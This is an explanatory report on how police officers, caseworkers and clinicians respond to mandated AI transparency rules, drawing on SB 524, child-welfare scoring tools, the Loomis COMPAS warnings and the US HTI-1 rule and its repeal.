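# How frontline users of AI tools respond to mandated transparency requirements

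## What transparency rules ask of police officers, caseworkers and clinicians

An AI transparency requirement is a binding duty to give a specified audience specified information about an AI tool or its use. Legislatures and agencies have written such duties for police departments, hospitals and welfare offices, and more recently for the companies that train the most capable AI models. An organisation usually holds the duty, but much of the work of meeting it falls to the frontline officers, caseworkers, nurses and doctors who use AI tools in individual cases.

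When a police officer in California uses software to draft an incident report from body-camera audio, the finished report must name the program, include a fixed sentence stating that AI wrote it fully or in part, and bear the officer's signature vouching for the facts. Vince (2025) reported in a trade article, *New Calif. Law Outlines New AI Police Reporting Guidelines*, that the duty would start on 1 January 2026 and that the notice would go on each page. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, allows the notice either on each page or within the body of the report. The difference is small, but an officer is more likely to learn the rule from a briefing or a template than from the Penal Code, and so may learn a slightly different version.

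### Disclosure to staff and disclosure by staff

The officer's notice is an example of disclosure by staff, which is information that frontline staff must themselves give or record. In disclosure to staff, the maker of a tool or the employer must give information to the people who use it. For example, a US health rule required 31 items of information about predictive tools in certified record software. Debates about transparency often fail to distinguish the two, and a rule drafter who does the same will probably put the check in the wrong place.

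When rules require disclosure to staff, the maker of an AI tool informs the employer in a document, and the employer informs the clinician or caseworker. A regulator or buyer can confirm that the document exists and has no blank fields, but can't tell from it whether a nurse has ever opened it. The maker pays to write the document, but the time nurses spend reading it isn't included in any compliance budget.

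The closest older analogue is the safety data sheet for workplace chemicals. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil 2007), which compares eighteen disclosure policies, describes the US federal rules that have required employers since 1983 to inform workers about hazardous substances on site. One study it cites found that workers understood only about 60 percent of what the sheets contained. Understanding more might not have helped much, because a worker who understood the hazard still had to change jobs or persuade a manager to buy a different chemical. The book rates the sheets' influence as low on workers' decisions and moderate on manufacturers' choice of suppliers. AI tools plausibly follow the same pattern. A caseworker may learn that a risk score performs badly for some families, but the official who signs the purchase contract decides whether to replace the software.

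When staff must make the disclosure, the officer informs people outside the department, identified in a California Legislature analysis of SB 524 as prosecutors, defense attorneys and courts. The statute names no inspecting body and no penalty, so in practice checking compliance may depend on a defense lawyer who suspects something and asks for the records. The state reimburses local agencies only if a state commission finds that the act imposes mandated costs, and no dollar value is assigned to the officer's own time. Associations representing police chiefs and rank-and-file officers both opposed the bill, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

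### Discretion under a heavy caseload

Discretion is the room staff have to decide how a rule applies to a particular case. The standard account of it is political scientist Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). The book argued that police officers, teachers, social workers and others who deal directly with the public make policy as well as carry it out, because their individual decisions add up to the policy that citizens experience.

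Legislators cannot simply remove this discretion, because some situations are too complicated to reduce to instructions and society wants judges and teachers to notice what is unusual about a person. Adding rules does not reliably reduce it either. Lipsky observed that welfare regulations were encyclopedic and constantly changing, and that police officers could not make an arrest for every infraction they saw. Staff in that position have to enforce rules selectively.

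Managers want results that match the agency's objectives, while frontline staff need to get through the day's cases safely and with some self-respect. In Lipsky's account, staff therefore develop shortcuts and follow the agency policies that carry serious sanctions. Such sanctions have to be few, since "if everything receives priority, nothing does." A transparency requirement is one more instruction for staff to follow, and it usually benefits someone other than the person filling in the form.

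Rules at US Veterans Administration hospitals barred doctors from treating outpatients, except for tests before an expected admission. Doctors who thought a patient needed treatment but not a bed appear to have used this exception, recording the patient as awaiting an admission that seldom came. The hospitals then introduced a category that openly allowed outpatient care. In one hospital, the new category took in 148 patients in five months, while the pre-admission list fell from 122 to 73, and 51 patients moved directly from that list to the new category. This is one hospital over a few months, and Lipsky inferred the doctors' motives from the numbers. Still, it is a warning for anyone who plans to rely on a form, because the doctors made the record less accurate so that they could practise medicine as they thought right.

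*Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* objects that Lipsky paid too little attention to managers, who have considerable discretion and shape the discretion of everyone below them. The objection applies to SB 524, which requires each agency to maintain a policy. A police chief therefore makes choices about templates, training and software settings before any officer decides anything about a report. If a notice is missing, either the chief or the officer may be at fault.

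Lipsky described a shortage of time in public services, but the many clinicians who work in private ones face it too. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) cites research finding that following guidelines for just ten chronic illnesses would take more time than primary care physicians have for all their patients.

### The steps between a rule and its effect

A disclosure changes what happens in a case only if somebody makes it and the intended reader notices it, opens it, understands it and acts on it. If, for example, each of these five steps succeeded 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). Real steps are not independent, since a doctor who opens a document will probably also understand it, but this example shows how a rule can seem to work well at every step and still have little effect.

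Whoever discloses information takes the first step in this chain, and the recipient must take the other four. Frontline staff may be in either position, receiving information from an AI tool's maker or their employer, or disclosing it to a lawyer, patient or benefit claimant.

A transparency policy can also change behaviour without achieving its purpose. Fung and colleagues distinguish between policies that change nobody's behaviour, policies that change it in the wrong direction, and policies that advance their purpose. They give the example of a shopper who reads a nutrition label and switches to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat. Similarly, a clinician who reads about a tool's error rate might start to ignore its correct warnings as well as its false ones.

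Fung and colleagues argue that information gets through the chain when it fits into people's routines. Facts affect a decision when they reach people at the time and place of deciding, in a form those people can use, and help with something they already want to do. Los Angeles County's restaurant grades meet all these conditions, because people deciding where to eat can see a letter grade in the restaurant's window. Research that Fung and colleagues review linked the grades to better hygiene and fewer hospital admissions for food-related illness. Of the eight policies they examined most closely, only the restaurant grades and corporate financial reporting had become highly embedded in users' decisions, and investors rely heavily on brokers and analysts to interpret the financial reports.

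The routines of the people who disclose also matter. Restaurants changed because customers' choices affected their takings. Some company executives said they first paid attention to their firms' total toxic pollution when legislation made them sign the reports. Signing may make a police officer pay attention too, although an executive signs one such report a year and an officer may sign several in a shift. The officer also rarely learns whether anyone read the notice, and so lacks the response that would normally keep a discloser careful.

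### The dispute over mandated disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider survey consumer credit, medical consent, contract terms and many other areas, and conclude that mandated disclosure "chronically fails to accomplish its purpose." They criticise laws that make an expert party give standard information to an inexperienced one, who is then supposed to study it and choose well. Most people do not want to study it, and many could not use it if they did. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote more bluntly that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed."

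Much of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence concerns frontline professionals who must make disclosures. Two surveys of the warnings that American police give suspects about their rights found 945 distinct versions in 638 jurisdictions, ranging from 21 to 408 words. One hospital unit used a single consent statement for all its procedures and thrust it at patients just before each one. In a French survey, 44 percent of rheumatologists regularly told patients about possible serious side effects and 7 percent about life-threatening ones, while 88 percent fairly often or always explained the dangers of not taking the drug. The researchers suspected that the doctors feared patients would abandon treatment. Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that such reasons can be sensible, even admirable. This is awkward for anyone drafting a disclosure rule, because a conscientious doctor may withhold a disclosure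 as readily as an indifferent one.

Those who replied mostly concede the failures but dispute how far they generalise. Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, distinguished disclosures meant to help a buyer choose from those meant to push a seller to improve, and called the claim that disclosure almost never works "far too broad." On that view, a company that must publish its tool's error rate has a reason to lower it even if no nurse ever reads the figure. The pressure must still come from someone who does read it, such as a hospital buyer or a journalist.

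Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, accepted that people often don't read long documents written for careful deliberation, but pointed out that a disclosure can also work on quick, intuitive judgment. A warning beside a risk score works differently from a technical file three clicks away. Bubb rejected a general presumption against disclosure and called for tests of which disclosures work. Eric Orts, in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, offered counter-examples including fuel-economy figures and securities reporting. Orts's other examples, passports and tax returns, do not really answer Ben-Shahar and Schneider, since people don't file tax returns to help an inexperienced reader make a choice.

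They do, however, resemble the police notice. A tax return gives a specialist authority something to check, just as a notice on a police report gives a defense lawyer something to question. The lawyer has training and a strong motive to look, so the case against disclosure is much weaker where it concerns readers, though it still applies in full to officers.

With disclosure to staff, by contrast, the main doubt is whether anyone reads it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider allow an important exception for people who make a decision regularly, since they become expert at it. A nurse who sees the same alert forty times a week has far more practice than a first-time mortgage borrower. But the nurse may become expert in the alert and not in the document about how its maker built and tested it. On disclosure in general, Bubb seems to have the stronger argument, which is that the record justifies suspicion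 of any untested disclosure but not giving up on disclosure altogether.

### Four responses, and the evidence for each

Frontline staff may understand a disclosure, use it, game it or resent it, and one person can do several of these at once. Staff understand a disclosure if they can relate the information to the case at hand, not just recite it. They use it if they do something differently because of it, such as seeking a second opinion or making an override, a decision that departs from what the tool recommended. When staff are the ones disclosing, use means giving a truthful and specific notice.

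Gaming means meeting the wording of a rule, or arranging to fall outside it, in a way that defeats its purpose. The most commonly suspected form is boilerplate, standard wording that meets the formal requirement but conveys nothing about the particular tool or case. The term has another meaning in legal writing. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) use it only for people, such as loan applicants, who exploit knowledge of a system to get a result they do not deserve. They also argue that developers and deployers invoke the fear of such gaming to keep their own choices secret.

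Resentment is the belief that a rule is illegitimate or a burden with no benefit. Workers can resent a rule and still comply with it fully, so an employer who looks only at completed forms will miss the resentment.

Researchers and inspectors have five main kinds of evidence about these responses.

| Evidence | What it can show | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Why staff ignore, adapt or dislike a rule | People misremember their conduct or present it favourably |
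| Field data on real cases | What staff decided under an ordinary workload | Staffing, software and policy may have changed at the same time |
| Experiments | Whether a disclosure caused a change in understanding or decisions | Invented cases carry no queue and no consequences |
| Audits of documents | Whether required disclosures exist and are complete | A complete form may be false, and undeclared AI use leaves no form |
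| Access logs | Who opened a document, when and how often | Opening a page is not reading it |

An inspector who wants to know whether a rule works will usually need two kinds of evidence. An access log can show that clinicians never open a model card, a short structured document on a model's purpose, data, performance and limits, but the inspector needs interviews to learn whether they could not find it or saw no point in it. An audit of police reports can count the notices, but estimating how many are missing requires a separate record of AI use, such as the software's own logs.

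Few studies directly test a legally mandated AI disclosure. The laws are recent, and when a statute binds every department in a state on the same day, researchers have no unaffected department in that state for comparison. Much of the usable evidence comes instead from notices that researchers wrote for experiments, explanations that employers chose to provide, and older mandates such as the chemical data sheets. Volunteers in an experiment have time to read, so their results probably overstate how well a disclosure would work for staff on a busy ward. Voluntary schemes carry no penalties, so evidence from them may understate what staff would do if a supervisor were checking.

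## Checking that staff know a tool is an algorithm and understand what they are told about it

A caseworker can fill in the same scoring form every week for years without thinking of it as AI. Anyone checking whether a transparency requirement works should therefore first find out whether staff know that an algorithm, a fixed procedure that turns recorded facts into a score or recommendation, plays any part in the decision. The next questions are what staff think the tool uses and predicts, and whether they can say when it is likely to be wrong. This order saves effort because a nurse who doesn't realise that an alert comes from a predictive model has no reason to look up its error rate.

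### Whether staff know that an algorithm is involved

*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) describes eight months of fieldwork at a child-welfare agency in the midwestern United States, where the researchers attended 55 meetings and interviewed 20 staff. The agency used four scoring tools. Staff most often discussed Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS), which the state required. A caseworker rates a foster child's behaviour and needs within 30 days of the child's arrival and again every six months. The software turns those ratings into a recommended level of foster care and a rate of pay for the foster parents.

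Seventeen of the 20 interviewees did not recognise CANS or Seven Essential Ingredients as algorithms. Teams used Seven Essential Ingredients to score how trauma was affecting a child and the child's carers. Yet caseworkers had to pass a certification in CANS, and its training material described it as an algorithm and explained its purposes. Checking only the training material and certificates would not have revealed that most interviewees did not recognise CANS as an algorithm.

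Interviewees caught on quickly once the interviewer drew attention to the automated parts. While explaining how she thought CANS worked, one consultant realised aloud that staff entered the scores and the tool generated the rate. She evidently already knew the tool's inputs and outputs but had never called it an algorithm. The figure of 17 out of 20 therefore partly measures vocabulary. A survey would have found what she knew by asking what happened after she entered the scores, but not by asking whether she used algorithms at work.

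Staff were less sure who ran the tool. Seventeen could not tie CANS to any one role or place in the agency, since caseworkers entered the ratings, data specialists tracked them and finance staff approved the payments. Saxena and colleagues conclude that caseworkers distrusted the algorithms more because they were poorly aware of them and because the tasks were spread across the agency. Lack of awareness may have contributed, but it looks like a minor cause. Staff also failed to recognise Seven Essential Ingredients as an algorithm, yet 17 of them liked it because it helped a team think through a case. They disliked CANS because it looked only at the past 30 days of behaviour and tied a child's mental health score to money, and labelling it an algorithm would not have fixed either problem.

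Awareness can also be patchy where the law formally provides for a tool. Virginia was the first US state to build risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines, but *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2018) found that some judges there were not fully aware that they could use it at sentencing. The judges had received almost no training on the subject. A judge who ignores a risk score is exercising discretion only if they know about it.

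A drafter can reduce these problems by requiring employers to identify each tool by the name shown on screen and to say who maintains it. Readers of a general notice that the agency uses algorithms have to guess which forms it covers.

### What the tool uses and what it predicts

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in 2016 to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. When someone phones the county's hotline, a call screener gathers information and runs the tool, which uses the county's administrative records to produce a score from 1 to 20. A higher score means a greater predicted risk that the child will later enter foster care. The screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor decides. If the score is 18 or more, a supervisor who does not want an investigation must record an override with written reasons.

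Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors who worked with the tool. Most knew very little about how it worked or what data it used, even after years of daily use. They remembered being trained to run it and view the score, but few recalled being given an authoritative account of the inputs. The tool's designers and administrators had deliberately withheld this information, fearing that staff who knew the inputs would manipulate them. The county had meanwhile published documentation on the web, so the policy kept little secret and could easily leave staff knowing less about the score than an interested member of the public.

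Staff developed their own theories of how the tool worked by betting informally on scores, discussing surprising ones across the office, and running the tool with and without a particular family member. Much of what they inferred was correct. They believed that younger alleged victims and repeated reports about a family raised the score, and both generally did. They also believed that more people on a report meant a higher score. This was true of parents, alleged perpetrators and victims, but the model gave the number of children a negative weight. One supervisor thought that receiving public assistance drove scores up, although the county had removed welfare records from the model in November 2018. Several staff thought the type of allegation made little or no difference, but the model had included broad categories of allegation since 2018.

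The last two errors would have been accurate descriptions of the earlier model. Some staff had worked with the tool since it began, so they may have learned it correctly and never heard that it had changed.

Having to guess how the score worked affected how staff treated it. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 on a rerun with no apparent change to the inputs, and some workers came to see the tool as unreliable after experiences like this. Staff still thought about how what they typed would affect the score, even though information about it was withheld. One participant, who believed that allegation type counted, tried not to overdo the allegations when they might raise the score unfairly.

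The fear of manipulation was still reasonable. At the agency that Saxena and colleagues studied, caseworkers routinely inflated CANS ratings to get foster parents a better payment rate, and half the interviewees said that new staff learned to do this from colleagues and experience. But most of these people had not thought of CANS as an algorithm. They could manipulate a score as long as they had a reason to and knew whether to raise or lower it. Separating the ratings from the payments would probably have protected the data better than keeping staff uninformed.

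Misunderstanding what a score predicts is more serious than misjudging one input. Allegheny's tool estimated the risk of certain bad outcomes over two years, while call screeners were mainly trying to establish whether a child was safe now. A screener who takes a score of 19 to mean that a child is in immediate danger has misread the tool, even if they know its inputs well. Some staff thought long-term risk had no place in their decision, and others thought it could complement their own judgment but were unsure how to combine the two.

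Sometimes the display doesn't fully show what the tool has predicted. Pennsylvania's sentencing tool sorts defendants into low, typical and high risk of reconviction. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), the judge sees "Additional Information" if the risk is either low or high, and "NA" if it is typical. "Additional Information" is a prompt to order a background report on the defendant, but it doesn't show whether the risk is low or high. An earlier version showed the score and where it fell among other defendants' scores, but the state's sentencing commission removed this after public criticism. Pruss interviewed 15 judges and found that they overwhelmingly ignored the tool, partly because of how information about it reached them. Those judges probably knew more about risk tools than their colleagues did, since people interested in a subject are more likely to agree to an interview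 about it.

### Warnings about when a tool fails

The best-known attempt to tell professionals about a tool's weaknesses comes from *State v. Loomis* (2016; full text on FindLaw), a Wisconsin Supreme Court decision about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe, treated the calculation as a trade secret, and Loomis, the defendant, argued that this kept him from challenging his score's accuracy. The court let judges consider COMPAS scores, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required a written warning in any pre-sentence report that contains a score.

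Under the ruling, the warning must state that the company has withheld how it weighs factors and calculates scores, and that the scores identify high-risk groups, not individuals. It must also state that some studies question whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, that nobody has yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing. The court expected officials to update the warning as evidence came in, for instance by removing the caution about Wisconsin once someone had tested the tool there. Many disclosure rules have no provision for updates, and the Allegheny staff's outdated beliefs suggest why they need one.

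The warning is weak guidance for a judge using a score. It gives reasons to be careful but doesn't indicate how careful to be or in which direction the score might be wrong. The court's opinion includes a more usable finding that the court left out of the warning. A 2010 California study found that COMPAS met the conventional standard of accuracy for general reoffending but not for violent reoffending. A judge could act on that by giving the violence score less weight.

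Two concurring opinions show that even the court found the subject hard. One justice wrote separately because the majority had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably, although judges could lawfully consider the score but not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson called the court's "lack of understanding" of COMPAS a significant problem. At oral argument the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and got few answers, and the court had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe. Abrahamson would have required sentencing judges to set out on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the case. This would have tested judges' understanding at each sentencing, although busy judges might soon have started using boilerplate.

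*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* tested the Wisconsin warnings on 878 Americans who had jury experience. Participants judged fifty past cases whose outcomes the researchers knew. The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of the risk of reoffending, so people had evidently absorbed some of their content. But the warnings did not change decisions on whether to grant bail, or make participants better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Neither plainer language nor information about the predictions' low accuracy made a real difference.

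Participants followed the advice less only when the researchers combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers, and this drop was larger for advice that was closer to the truth. They had learned to distrust the tool in general without learning to recognise its mistakes. The participants were lay people deciding on bail. An experienced judge passing sentence may do better, but the warnings give a judge no more help in telling a good score from a bad one.

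Evidence from Wisconsin's courts is harder to interpret. In the thesis *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism*, Loudermilk Bhatia (2024) found that COMPAS risk levels may not correspond to the length of sentences there, and inferred that judges depart from them. That pattern could arise because judges heeded the warning or because they never looked at the score. It could also arise because the court had barred them from using the score to set the severity of a sentence.

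### Turning performance figures into false alerts

Knowing how often a tool fails is more useful than knowing that it can fail, but the usual figures are easy to misread. Makers of clinical tools often report sensitivity, the share of patients with a condition for whom the tool raises an alert, and specificity, the share of patients without the condition for whom it raises none. A nurse responding to an alert needs to know how likely it is to be false, which depends on both figures and on the base rate, the share of all patients who have the condition.

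Suppose that a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, and that 5 percent of patients on a ward develop sepsis. Out of 1,000 patients, 50 develop it and the tool flags 40 of them. The other 950 do not, but the tool flags 10 percent of them, which is 95. The ward gets 135 alerts, of which 95, or about 70 percent, are false. As a formula:

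share of alerts that are false = (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

With these numbers, the share of alerts that are false is 0.095 ÷ 0.135, or about 0.70. A nurse who read "specificity 90 percent" might well expect one alert in ten to be false.

In an intensive care unit where 20 percent of patients develop sepsis, the same tool would raise 160 correct alerts and 80 false ones per 1,000 patients, so only a third of its alerts would be false. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same among sicker patients, which they may not. Because the share of false alerts varies in this way, a maker can't print a single figure on the label that is accurate for every hospital. A drafter who wants nurses to have this number should require hospitals to calculate it for each ward from their own records.

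Overall accuracy can mislead even more. The sepsis tool classifies 89.5 percent of the 1,000 ward patients correctly, but software that never raised an alert would be right about 95 percent of them.

*Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (Veale, Van Kleek and Binns, 2018) draws on interviews with 27 people who built or managed public-sector prediction tools in five countries. One was designing a system to predict car accidents for a regional police department. Very few of its 40 million records involved a crash, so the system appeared to be 100 percent accurate, which impressed senior managers, but only 20 percent of its positive predictions were right. The modeller believed people only really understood the predictions when told that there was a one in five chance of an accident in a particular place the next day.

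That is one modeller's impression of colleagues, mostly managers, and clinicians may read such figures better or worse. A hospital can test its own staff in an afternoon by giving some nurses the tool's sensitivity and specificity, telling others that "about seven in ten of these alerts are false", and asking both groups how many of the next ten alerts they expect to be false.

### How much staff need to know

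Staff can use a tool sensibly without knowing how to rebuild it. In Allegheny, the best reasons for disagreeing with a score came from what workers knew about the family. One high score seemed to reflect the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In other cases, separated parents had raised the score by repeatedly reporting each other. Kawakami and colleagues think such knowledge helps explain why, in earlier data, workers often overrode mistaken scores. To apply this knowledge, a screener has to know that the tool counts past reports and relatives' records but can't take account of the circumstances behind them, and knowing the exact weights would add little.

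This is the case for working knowledge, which means knowing what a tool predicts and over what period, which main facts affect the result, what it leaves out, how often it is wrong in the user's own setting, and what to do when it seems wrong. It excludes the type of model and the mathematics. The strongest evidence against this limit is that staff asked for more. Eight of the 13 Allegheny workers wanted to know the specific factors and how the model weighted them. One suggested showing the three biggest influences beside each score. That would be an explanation, meaning information shown with a single output about why the system produced it.

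A short list of the main inputs, showing whether each one raises or lowers the score, would meet much of that request. It would also correct mistakes like the one about the number of children, which general advice to use judgment could not. A full table of weights for a model with hundreds of variables would not help someone with a caller on the line.

Agencies can also reduce the problem by choosing simpler tools. One contractor told Veale and colleagues about building a knife-crime risk score for a city police department. After agreeing with the police on a target of about 75 percent accuracy, the contractor cut the variables from 18,000 to eight so that people could see how the score worked. Eight inputs are few enough for an officer to learn, but listing a model's inputs can make people distrust it. An analytics lead at a tax agency had found that people lost faith in a model that omitted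 their favourite risk indicator, without looking at how well it performed.

### Running a comprehension test

A rule-maker can test what staff know about a tool directly, before a rule takes effect or during an inspection. The test should use the real disclosure and a random sample of the tool's users, including new staff and night shifts, and take place during paid hours. The opening question should not mention AI or algorithms, because answers in the interviews about CANS changed quickly after a prompt. The questions below are for a child-abuse hotline like Allegheny's, except the last, which uses the sepsis example.

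| What to check | Question | Answer that shows understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Whether staff know an algorithm is involved | Here is a screenshot from your system. Where does this number come from? | Software calculates it from the county's records |
| What it predicts | A report scores 19. What does that mean for this child? | A high risk of entering care in the next two years, and not necessarily danger today |
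| What it uses | Does the score depend on whether the family receives welfare benefits? | No, not since the 2018 change |
| When it fails | The father on the report is in jail and has no contact with the child. Could that affect the score? | Yes, his record may make it too high |
| How often it fails | Of the next ten sepsis alerts on this ward, how many will be false? | About seven |

The best test questions come from the wrong answers that staff already give one another, so it is worth spending a day listening to staff before writing the test. The tester should allow "don't know" as an answer and count it separately from wrong answers, because a screener who knows that she doesn't know the inputs can look them up, while one who is confidently wrong will not.

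A score alone does not show whether people learned anything from the disclosure, so the tester can give it to a randomly chosen half of the sample before the test and to the rest afterwards, and compare the two groups' scores. A second test some weeks later shows how much people remember.

A small sample can reveal widespread misunderstanding, but it is too imprecise to confirm that enough staff understand. If 13 of 20 staff answer a question correctly, the true figure for the whole workforce could plausibly be anywhere from about 43 to 82 percent. With 65 correct out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 55 to 74 percent. Any pass mark is a judgment, but it should be higher for questions where a mistake could hurt someone. It should also apply to each question separately, so that correct answers to easy questions can't offset a dangerous misunderstanding.

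Employers should report the results for groups and treat a poor result as a reason to rewrite the disclosure. Allegheny's workers already felt that an analytics team was watching how often they overrode the tool, and some said they sometimes went along with scores against their own judgment. Such staff would probably see a test that records their names as more surveillance and share the answers with each other. The employer should also repeat the test whenever the maker changes the tool's inputs or what it predicts, since staff's correct beliefs about the tool can then become wrong.

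## Finding out whether staff open the information they are given

In a comprehension test, someone shows staff the disclosure, but in ordinary work a nurse has to find and open it herself, usually while doing something else. Whether clinicians do this became an issue in the dispute over a US federal rule on predictive tools in health record software. The regulator is withdrawing the rule, partly because it believes clinicians hardly ever looked at the information.

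### What HTI-1 required

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, certifies the software in which hospitals and doctors keep patient records. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes. Nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals use certified software, according to ONC figures cited by the California Department of Justice (2026). ONC can therefore affect most US hospitals by changing its certification requirements for developers.

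It did so in a rule known as HTI-1, completed in late 2023. The rule's requirements for predictive tools took effect in January 2025. Developers whose certified products included such a tool, for example one that warns of sepsis or estimates a patient's chance of returning to hospital, had to give users access to 31 source attributes. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule's repeal, these covered who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, its known risks, the data it learned from, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

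Two details of the rule affect how to interpret any figures on use. According to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a professional society for health IT, the descriptions had to be in plain language, but developers could display them directly, let users drill down to them, or link out to them. A developer could therefore comply while putting the information where a busy nurse was unlikely to see it. The trade publication Healthcare Dive also reported that developers had to enable access for "a limited set of identified users," so some clinicians who saw an alert may not have been able to open the descriptions behind it.

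The idea of a label for clinical AI began as a way to inform frontline clinicians. In 2020 Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label in *Presenting Machine Learning Model Information to Clinical End Users with Model Facts Labels*. They wanted clinicians to know when to use a model's output and when not to. They filled in an example for a sepsis model, with directions and warnings like those on a medicine packet, but did not test whether clinicians would read such a label.

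In HTI-1, ONC assumed that the attributes would help both health care organisations and individual professionals decide whether to adopt or use a tool. Its estimate of the benefits was based on organisations choosing more accurate tools. For sepsis alone, ONC predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years. Most of those savings would have to come from purchasing decisions, since ward nurses don't choose which sepsis model their hospital runs.

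### The evidence ONC had

ASTP/ONC (2025) proposed removing every source attribute requirement, along with the duty to manage risks. The proposal, HTI-5, came out on 29 December 2025, just under a year after hospitals first got access to the attributes.

The proposal's only positive evidence about clinicians was a report from developers that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to engage with the attributes during care. ONC's source was a letter of 16 April 2025 from the EHR Association, a trade group of companies that make electronic health record software. The group was suggesting rules for ONC to cut, and it wrote about three and a half months after the first deployments. Its members may well have heard this from customers, and the explanation is believable, but they also had to pay for the requirement.

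ONC also noted that it had "no publicly available evidence" that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified a source attribute. It knew of no hospital that had removed a deficient algorithm or tested one on local data because of the rule, and of no published research showing that the attributes had improved how organisations evaluated AI. It concluded that its original assumption about the attributes' value was incorrect.

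Those statements could all be true even if thousands of people had opened the attributes. Evidence of that would be in the record software's logs, if the software recorded openings at all, but hospitals and developers do not ordinarily publish them. ONC cited no logs, survey or interviews. The lack of published research is also weak evidence after less than a year, because researchers need time to collect data and publish.

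ONC could have learned much more from a small sample. Suppose it had chosen 30 hospitals at random, confirmed that their software recorded when staff opened the attributes, and found that nobody had. If one hospital in ten had been using them, the chance of this result would be only about 4 percent (0.9³⁰), so ONC could have said with some confidence that fewer than a tenth did. If it had instead found one hospital with regular use, it would have known where to look for benefits.

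ONC might have dropped the rule even with better figures, because it had other reasons. Developers objected that the requirements applied to certified software but not to similar health AI sold by other companies, and ONC acknowledged that it lacked the authority to regulate all developers alike. It also accepted the developers' argument that the requirements were burdensome and held back innovation, and it cited a January 2025 executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

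ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reported that it cuts 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises seven. ONC had proposed cutting 34, and although it dropped 20 of those cuts, it still removed the source attributes and the risk management duty. The estimated $1.55 billion saving reported in Pennic (2026), *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, is for the whole rule, not just the removal of the source attributes.

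The removal takes effect on 28 December 2026, so the requirement will have lasted just under two years. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress on the rule, confirms that date and adds that three of the rule's amending instructions do not take effect until 1 January 2027.

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons in the final rule were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The proposal gave no figure for how often clinicians opened the cards.

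### Whether "rarely opened" means "useless"

A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the label, according to Nonalgorithmic, and some argued that its real readers were hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams. Michael Craige, a company founder, argued similarly in *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), an opinion article in The Regulatory Review, that the rule "was never meant primarily to inform individual clinicians" and that purchasing officers, compliance leads and quality committees needed standard information to compare vendors. His claim about the rule's purpose is slightly overstated, since ONC had named professionals as well as organisations, but it fits ONC's estimate of the benefits.

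If this is right, the share of clinicians who open the attributes is almost no guide to their value. Suppose 2,000 clinicians at a hospital would receive alerts from a sepsis tool, and a committee of eight decides whether to buy it. If all eight read the attributes and no clinician does, only 0.4 percent of the potential readers have opened them, but the committee could still keep a bad tool away from all 2,000 clinicians and their patients.

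Some faults are also visible only to the committee. The California Department of Justice's comment, a letter from Attorney General Rob Bonta, describes a widely used tool for selecting patients for extra care, which researchers examined in *Science* in 2019. The tool treated high health care costs as a sign of medical need. Because Black patients tended to have less access to care, they cost less, so the tool underestimated how ill they were. A nurse looking at one patient's score could hardly have spotted this, but a committee that read "predicts cost" under the tool's output would have had reason to question the vendor.

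In his letter, Bonta answered ONC's reasons one by one and gave the most detailed evidence that hospitals wanted the information. His office began asking California hospitals in August 2022 how they dealt with racial and ethnic disparities in commercial decision tools. Many said they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how vendors built the models, and reported that vendors often treated important information as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but had not checked whether this reduced bias.

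The letter also cites the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90 percent of the more than 150 members who answered its survey in March 2025 rated AI transparency as important. The coalition also deployed model cards in 36 health systems.

This is better evidence that people want the information than that they use it. The California inquiry began before HTI-1 existed, so it shows that hospitals lacked something the rule might supply. People who join a coalition on responsible health AI will naturally rate transparency highly, and some of those surveyed worked for technology companies or universities. The 36 health systems provide evidence closer to actual use, but deploying a card only makes the information available, and the letter doesn't include how many people read the cards.

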